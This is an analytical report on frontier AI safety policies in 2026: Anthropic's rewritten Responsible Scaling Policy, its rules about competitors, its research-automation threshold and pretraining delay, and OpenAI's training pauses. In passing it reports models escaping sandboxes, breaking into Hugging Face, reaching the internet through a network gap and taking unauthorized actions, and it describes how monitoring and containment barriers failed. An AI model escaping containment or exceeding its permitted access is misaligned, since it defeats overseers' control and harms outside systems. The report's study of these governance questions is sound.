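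For self-improvement, the clause could shorten a halt by lowering the standard OpenAI must meet to end it. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could easily be more protective, and the main obstacle would be the condition about overall risk. The clause may not last, since OpenAI plans to change the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of how much computing a careless rival could save.

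Google DeepMind says some of its mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. When it assesses misuse, it considers what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations. It does not list this consideration for deployment safeguards covering machine-learning research, though it can still judge its security by comparison with other models.

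"Someone else is already doing it" is a much weaker excuse for automating AI research than for releasing a chatbot. Suppose a rival's unguarded chatbot already gives a terrorist group a 5% chance of building a weapon. A second, equally helpful chatbot adds very little, because the group needs only one. Now suppose two companies automate their research, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a model that escapes its control. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost twice the risk from one company. The combined risk would be lower than this if the companies' methods tended to fail together, or if the more careful company's research made the other one safer.

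### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this language. Anthropic also dropped the escalating safety levels it had planned for future models and replaced its two research thresholds with one, initially defined as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. It did not lower its existing protections.

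The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally" commit to the industry-wide recommendations. It nevertheless expects to keep meeting those on simpler chemical and biological weapons and on sabotage. For research automation, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. A company can lead a careless industry and still be far below the standard it recommends.

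### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's official reason for its clause is a collective action problem. It argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, Anthropic says, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

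Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes the remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Kaplan denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn and said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better.

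Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, was more concerned with flaws in the old policy. The company's leaders thought it had a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

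Karnofsky also thought the policy was distorting Anthropic's judgment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have severely damaged the company, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

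This is useful evidence from an insider that the incentive to answer "not yet" is real, but it does not show that dropping the pause was the right remedy. Anthropic reduced the consequences of crossing the threshold, but it could have relieved the same pressure by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed it.

Karnofsky also does not think that a pause would necessarily alert the world. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risks are low but cannot persuade others that they are high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite work that included a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier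 to raise money and recruit.

Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not see the race as a coordination problem. He says it does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, because he thinks some companies not far behind would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. A company's promise to be careful if its competitors are could help those that want to slow down but are afraid to do it alone, but it will not change the behaviour of those that would rather race. Karnofsky therefore thinks both the upsides and the downsides of Anthropic's commitments about competitors are "pretty low".

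### Anthropic's rules about competitors

These commitments are in an appendix to the policy. The table gives the rules in version 3.4, which are the same as in version 3.0.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a model past the research threshold, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
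| Strong evidence that all those at or near the threshold can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can match them |
| Strong evidence that one has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The two rules that can require a delay apply only to models past the research automation threshold, so they had little effect before Anthropic declared in November 2026 that the threshold had been met.

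When Anthropic has a clear lead, its promise is in one respect stricter than the limit on training that it replaced. That limit depended only on security, whereas the new rule calls for an argument that also covers misalignment. The delay can also apply to both development and deployment. But the rule is harder to trigger than to end, because it applies only if there is clear evidence of a lead and stops applying once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant.

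Anthropic makes these judgments itself and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a rule applies. Karnofsky says it is hard to find out about competitors' safeguards, and even about the abilities of models they are still training or using only internally. He opposed a promise to pause whenever such evidence was missing, because it could commit Anthropic to a very damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea. So when Anthropic knows little about its competitors, it will usually be free to continue.

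### Three invented races

Suppose that Anthropic has a model past the threshold but cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

Suppose Anthropic's nearest rival is twelve months behind and keeps to its present pace. If the missing safety work takes six months, Anthropic delays for six months and resumes with a six-month lead. If the work takes eighteen months, Anthropic cannot finish it before the rival catches up. If Anthropic considers a three-month lead insignificant, it would delay for nine months and then be free to continue with only half the work done.

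If two rivals are one month behind Anthropic, and Anthropic has strong evidence that both can make the required argument, it must delay until it can do the same, even if both overtake it in the meantime. This rule is the most demanding, but probably the least likely to apply, because it requires strong evidence about every close competitor.

The third race has the same two rivals, but one of them has weak security and hardly checks its models for misalignment. Anthropic has no clear lead, because both rivals will soon have models past the threshold, and not all of its close competitors are careful. As a result, neither of the rules that require a delay applies. If the careful rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but can keep developing and releasing models in the meantime.

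A single careless company close behind therefore removes any required delay, however many careful companies there are. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic continue in this race without using an exception. Anthropic might also have continued under version 2.2, but it would have had to use an exception and acknowledge the risk.

### Marginal risk and the freedom to pause

Anthropic would still have to justify its decision in a Risk Report. It promises that if it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and defends continuing partly because its marginal risk is low, the report will also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe any benefits of continuing. The report would also cover what Anthropic had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

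If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This could be a useful check, because either body could stop the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer from proceeding on this argument.

But whether approval is required depends on the argument Anthropic uses, not on how dangerous its models are. In the third race, the two officials could go ahead without approval if they concluded that the risk was low or that the benefits justified it. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a major role. Anyone who wanted to avoid a vote would have a reason to say less about competitors in the report.

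On 2 April 2026, Anthropic added to the appendix that its rules about competitors do not prevent it from holding back in other circumstances. It said it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in those circumstances to make its models safer. The addition creates no new obligation, and Anthropic was already free to pause in such cases. But it corrects the impression that Anthropic would pause only if its competitors' behaviour required it.

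Karnofsky had written in February that pausing unilaterally might be right in some future circumstances, and that he had a private document describing them. He did not want Anthropic to commit to such a pause, because he had very little confidence that anyone could define the right circumstances in advance.

### Reactions to the rewrite

Many critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. Mowshowitz cites the Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from this impression because people relied on it when deciding whether to support the company.

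Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for making the commitments seem firmer than that. Drake Thomas, another employee, says that much of version 1.0 and many statements by staff presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment.

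The old exception is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did. It is a weaker defence of the new policy, which makes continuing the default in a close race. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first, which is true in a close race but not when Anthropic clearly leads. Mowshowitz and Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon a pledge it was not going to keep, but should still face consequences for having made it.

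Another objection is that a company can use a worse competitor as an excuse almost whenever stopping is expensive. The third race shows that the wording permits this. Kaplan's assurance that Anthropic will match its rivals if they all behave well does not meet this objection, because one of them may be careless. The better reply is that Anthropic must explain itself publicly and may need approval from its board and the Trust. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at significant cost.

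Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worried that dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning. They doubt the effect would be the same if Anthropic acknowledged in a Risk Report that the risk was too high but justified deployment anyway. Karnofsky's reply about the grey zone is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous. If Anthropic had concluded that the risk was unacceptable, the public would probably learn more from a pause than from another report.

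Williams and Freund were less worried than some because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They first reacted negatively, but came to prefer an honest change to a pledge the company would not keep, or one whose exception would encourage it to understate its marginal risk. They also welcomed the attention to models used only inside the company. They still thought Anthropic could have made more promises without waiting for its competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed very capable models.

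Chris Painter of METR had a different concern, warning that without binary thresholds there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Karnofsky thinks the old thresholds did not provide such a moment either, because there was no single line at which risk became both serious and obvious. This may be true of biological risk, where Anthropic spent months in the grey zone. But a threshold can also be useful because it forces a decision before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic made the kind of gradual change Painter had in mind in August, when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" and no rule required it to stop anything. Painter did like the emphasis on transparent risk reporting and a public safety roadmap.

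Without the threat of a pause, Anthropic may also have less reason to finish its safeguards. Karnofsky argues that most of the old policy's force came from a public goal that leaders supported. His best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He compares the new goals to a runner trying for a personal record, who runs faster than if they were trying for a world record. The comparison is plausible, but Anthropic postponed one of its first roadmap goals ten days before it was due. Missing a public goal may not embarrass a company enough to change its priorities.

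Williams and Freund also pointed out that Anthropic still set its own goals and judged its own progress. Karnofsky says the company did not require outside review sooner because the practice was new and it was hard to find qualified reviewers without conflicts of interest. Anthropic partly addressed the criticism on 29 April 2026, about two months after the rewrite, when it gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews.

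The rewrite could also encourage other developers to weaken their own pledges. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he does not believe such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. He would rather regulators heard plainly that they cannot leave the problem to companies. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes similarly argues that what AI companies tell the public partly determines political will.

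OpenAI has since made similar arguments about competition. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for leading developers to pace AI development together, with governments changing their incentives and helping to monitor them. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. It proposes shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. A rule binding every close competitor would remove the careless rival that lets Anthropic continue in the third race. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

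## What Anthropic did when it declared its threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic is so far the only developer to have declared its own research automation threshold met. It did so on 10 November 2026, among the risk warnings in its share prospectus, nine days before its shares began trading. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next generation of models until January. Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop anything, so the declaration did not necessarily trigger the delay, although the two came in roughly the order that an if-then commitment is supposed to produce.

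### Amodei's call for a slowdown in September

Two months before the declaration, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He was worried because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

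Amodei wanted every leading developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access. Amodei thought limits on pace needed industry-wide coordination, and that governments would have to support some of it because companies could face legal obstacles in arranging it themselves. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

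This was close to Anthropic's policy, under which a required delay depends on what competitors are doing. It gave little reason to expect the company to hold back on its own from a training run.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic filed the first version of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Zinner compared it with the two later amendments. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded that recursive self-improvement was the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that the company would not limit its pace unilaterally, except by letting in the evaluators.

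On 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration. It said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, translates more of the new passage. Anthropic told investors that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control.

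The system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated a week later, 9 November. In it, Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic also thought the model was not close to replacing all of its research staff, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

The next day, in the second amendment, Anthropic said it had determined "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" that it had met the threshold. It also removed the statement that it had not designated any current model.

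Zinner points out that the system card and the amendment are compatible. The system card describes a single model, while the amendment is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one.

It is less clear what changed in the eight days between "may imminently meet" and "have met". METR's estimate of a roughly doubled pace, published on 5 November between the two amendments, may have contributed. Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them and when, so outsiders have seen hardly any of the forecasts behind its conclusion.

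The prospectus was also a strange place to make the declaration. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to include every plausible warning. A prospectus also helps to sell shares, and 凤凰网 notes that a sceptic might dismiss talk of self-improving AI as publicity. Anthropic therefore had both legal and commercial reasons to declare the threshold met. Still, the declaration was probably more than legal caution or salesmanship, because METR had examined the company's internal data and estimated a similar pace.

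Anthropic said in the same amendment that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The appeal of an if-then commitment is that a company works out the implications beforehand, when it is under less pressure. Anthropic had a list of plans for this moment, but it evidently did not think they settled what to do next.

### The delay to the next model

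Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic was delaying pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had "recently decided" that training its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It delayed mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the main paragraph of the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post.

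That paragraph does not mention the research automation threshold. The delay and the determination may well be connected, because the reasons for the delay, alignment and the security of model weights, are the same two conditions that Anthropic's policies have attached to research automation. But pretraining was already due to start in November, and Amodei did not present the delay as a result of the determination.

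Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic therefore judges for itself when its condition has been met. In the notation used for the other pledges, the decision is D → S, where D is pretraining the next generation and S is the higher standard. It has the form of a conditional halt, but Anthropic adopted it when the training run was due instead of publishing it years ahead.

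Anthropic had been more specific about ending some of its earlier restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how the company paused training in some environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated spaces in which models run. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set security exit criteria for each reassigned team. The pauses followed incidents involving Claude and were not a response to the research threshold.

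### What else stopped and what continued

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a delay to training, although the headline refers to a release. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but this was a separate decision with a different end condition. The release pause lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It has already delayed some launches.

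Anthropic can still use an unreleased model for its own research, and only one measure in the essay directly limits this. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei called this an experiment, and Constantin reports that the period may grow longer.

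The waiting period slows research only a little when the new model is slightly better than the old one, because researchers can keep using the old one. Suppose they work at twice their unaided speed with the old model and would work at 2.2 times their unaided speed with the new one. In 14 days of waiting, they do 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 30.8, and they can make up the difference in a little over a day once they get the new model. If the new model would have let them work at four times their unaided speed, they fall 28 days' worth of unaided work behind and need a week to catch up. The rule therefore slows research most when a new model is a large advance, which is when a delay is most useful.

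In recent months, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Nolan reports that these moves are indefinite, and that more than 100 other employees, including several senior leaders, are now leaving the teams that build models. Constantin adds that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

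The delay covers the pretraining of one generation of models, and most other work continued. Anthropic can still use its existing models for research, and the paragraph announcing the delay does not limit further training of them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also points out that research and development did not stop. Anthropic may therefore recover some of the lost time.

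A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks, and the computing power, on the later stages of their training. Outsiders cannot rule this out from an announcement. Another commenter pointed to the staff transfers as a further sacrifice. The transfers are better evidence of sincerity than the delay, since a company that only wanted to relabel a gap in its schedule would have no need to move more than 100 people. A third commenter thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun working with might also be able to check, because they are supposed to have access similar to an employee's.

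Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its rivals kept their pace, losing a full six weeks would erase about half of it. The actual loss is probably smaller, because research continued.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise is weak evidence that voluntary delays don't always frighten shareholders, because it is only one day's price and Nolan mentions that rumours about an AI breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

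New shareholders would have had little power to prevent the delay. According to the prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and a company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Competition for customers and staff is therefore likely to put more pressure on Anthropic to resume than a shareholder vote would.

### What version 3.4 of the policy required

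Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy was in force when Anthropic made its determination. The table shows how the policy's main provisions applied to the situation in November.

| Provision | What it required after 10 November |
|---|---|
| Risk Report every three to six months | The next report by about February 2027, as would have been the case without the determination |
| Full outside review | Compulsory if Anthropic significantly redacts the public version of that report |
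| Analysis within 30 days | Only if Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed |
| Anthropic's own plans for the threshold | Work on security, record-keeping, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, with no duty to stop while this is incomplete |
| Strong arguments about weight theft and misalignment | Nothing unconditional, because Anthropic recommends these to the whole industry and does not promise to make them alone |
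| Rules about competitors | A delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals can show that they have contained the risk |

The outside review is the clearest new duty. Anthropic redacted its August Risk Report and has the same reason to redact the next one. Skipping the review would be hard to justify because Anthropic said without qualification that it had met the threshold, although one could argue that a finding about future models does not make the review compulsory.

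Before the determination, Anthropic had completed its plan to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties run between April and September to test its filters for biological weapons. At the end of November, however, Anthropic still considered its misuse classifiers too weak for general releases of new frontier models.

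This work also has little to do with research automation, since it mainly makes models harder for customers to misuse. The plans for record-keeping and alignment assessment are more relevant. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that as Claude accelerated the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" in ways that people might find hard to understand and control.

The rules about competitors were the only part of the policy that could have required a delay. A determination based on expected models could satisfy one part of the rule about a clear lead, but Anthropic would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a model past the threshold. It is very unlikely that Anthropic had such evidence, because Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had also written in September that recursive self-improvement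 was starting across the industry, and Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

The other rule requires strong evidence about the safety of every close competitor. In his first essay, Amodei describes the attack by OpenAI's agents as a warning to the whole industry and says that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He is unlikely to have written that if he had strong evidence that every close competitor had the risk under control.

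So neither rule appears to have applied, and Anthropic chose the delay. Amodei described the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral" and said he hoped to formalise them over time. These actions fit the passage that Anthropic added to its policy in April about pausing when the rules do not require it.

Anthropic held back a training run while rivals were a few months away, which counts in its favour. In February, critics had feared that without a binding promise it would continue whenever rivals were close, and Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. But the delay was voluntary, and nothing in version 3.4 would prevent Anthropic from starting pretraining in January with the new standard only partly met.

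### What version 2.2 would have required

If version 2.2, the policy Anthropic replaced in February 2026, had still been in force, a forecast about future models would not have been enough to trigger its safeguards, because its thresholds applied to particular models. But Anthropic would have had to show that its existing models were far enough below the thresholds, which would have been difficult in November.

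The entry-level threshold would have added little beyond an affirmative case, and Anthropic was publishing arguments of that kind anyway.

The threshold for dramatic acceleration would have mattered more. Anthropic called its assessment of Mythos 5.2 uncertain, and METR had similar doubts about the models from July. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking those models had not crossed the current threshold. If "dramatic acceleration" meant roughly the same in both versions of the policy, Anthropic would have struggled to show that Mythos 5.2 was safely below the threshold.

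Anthropic would then have needed at least ASL-4 security, a standard it had never set out in detail. By analogy with its rules for ASL-3, it would have had to protect Mythos 5.2 with interim measures as good as that standard, or delete the model's weights. It would also have had to stop training models at least as capable as Mythos 5.2 until it met the standard. If meeting it was as hard as Karnofsky thought, the stop could have lasted years.

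The old policy's exception for careless competitors might have let Anthropic lower its required safeguards, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Amodei has already done much of this in his essays. The policy would also have called for a statement that Anthropic was lowering a safeguard it had promised because a competitor had not adopted it, and the essays contain no such statement.

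On a plain reading, therefore, version 2.2 would have led to either a much longer halt or a public admission of that kind. Six weeks is more than version 3.4 required and probably far less than version 2.2 would have required without the exception. But Anthropic might not have kept to version 2.2, since it could have revised the policy before the threshold was met, as it did in February.

### The law Amodei proposes

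Amodei's second essay is mostly about what Congress should require of every developer. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or third parties licensed by them, would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says the government should be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public.

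Amodei would also make the waiting period compulsory and initially set it at perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying. A government agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent "full RSI", in which each generation of models builds the next without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

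Full RSI lies well beyond Anthropic's research automation threshold. A company can double its pace of research while people still direct the work, and METR found that Anthropic's staff were still directing it. The policy change Anthropic was considering in its prospectus concerns full RSI. If Anthropic adopts it, the company's firmest limit may be on removing people from the research process, and a doubled pace may mainly prompt it to report more and work harder on safeguards.

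As quoted by ABC News, the final principle would slow development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. This conditional halt would bind every company the law covers, including the careless competitor that makes Anthropic's own rules inapplicable. Amodei still rejects a general stop or pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

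He wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also says, in a passage reproduced in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

As of early December, Anthropic appears to have published neither a revised Responsible Scaling Policy nor a Risk Report covering the determination. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, it promised to publish more soon about overall trends in acceleration. It also plans to propose a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It must also decide that month whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining.

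## OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026

Before Anthropic put off its next training run, OpenAI had twice paused some of its own work. It disclosed the first pause on 18 August 2026 and says the second lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Each pause came after one of its models got past barriers meant to keep it off the internet.

### The pause disclosed in August

In July, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment during an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

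The other cause was Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that rating and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The "two-week pause" in the headlines was only one of several restrictions. The table lists what OpenAI held back between July and 18 August.

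| Work held back | How long | What OpenAI wanted first |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | From just after the July incident, with each type of work restarting separately | A more secure way to run code, and other changes where needed |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
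| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Many tasks involving Astra or hacking | Still paused on 18 August | A move to environments that met the strictest security standard |

Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This order was sensible because pausing safety research too can delay the safeguards the company is waiting for.

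The hold on the largest run resembles the halts in the safety frameworks more than the two-week pause does, because it depended partly on evidence about alignment and OpenAI set no end date. But OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not have told whether the company restarted too early.

OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense and gave no dates, so the public apparently learned of it after it was over. The company did not say who ordered the pause or invoke the halt clause in its framework. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

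OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a general tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the company's planned framework rewrite to models approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI was therefore changing its rules when they began to matter, as Anthropic had done in February.

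### The pause in September

On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

The August measures seem to have helped here. In July, OpenAI began its security response only after one of its internal services became unstable and stopped working. In September, its monitoring caught a much smaller breach almost at once, although the barriers still failed.

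In its safety case for this work, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it therefore stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

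This is a better example of a company acting on a failed safety argument than anything in Anthropic's Risk Reports. OpenAI had stated a testable assumption and stopped work when an event disproved it. But this assumption was easy to check, because a company can see from its network records that a model has been online. It has no comparable record of whether a model has hidden goals.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had to verify that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The article's headline links the pause to separate incidents on government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed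 hours earlier, but OpenAI's report gives the network gap as the reason.

The pause lasted twelve days, counting both the first and last day. OpenAI's other top models may have been idle for only about a week, since Condon places the decision on the wider halt at about 25 September, five days after the company stopped the affected run.

Unlike most other pauses, the September pause included a ban on tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said it defined tool use broadly. Because models need tools to run experiments or test code, the ban would have prevented these models from doing much AI research. Anthropic's later delay to pretraining left its researchers free to use the models they had. OpenAI's weaker models could presumably still help with research, but for a few days the company gave up much of the benefit of its best ones.

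### Whether research automation played a part

OpenAI did not cite its self-improvement threshold for either pause. Astra's Critical rating was for hacking, and the September pause followed a containment failure.

OpenAI came closest to linking the pauses to automated AI research in its August announcement, when it said that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made work on safeguards more urgent. This may refer partly to research done by AI, but OpenAI did not explain what caused the progress or make any restriction depend on it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including possible recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution". OpenAI cites this in a policy statement, where it also calls for international methods of deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

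Both pauses are therefore evidence about whether a company can stop and restart its work, but only indirect evidence about what OpenAI would do if AI took over its research. A breach happens on a particular day and is clear once the company has found it, while a speed-up in research emerges over months and its size can be disputed. Engineers can close a gap in a network within days, but the safeguards for automated research could take years if they include security against the most capable states or a convincing argument that a model has no dangerous goals.

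### Faster halts

After the September incident, OpenAI rebuilt its training environments so that frontier models have no live internet access. It added separate barriers, so that one fault should not let a model out, and it uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that these tests found new weaknesses.

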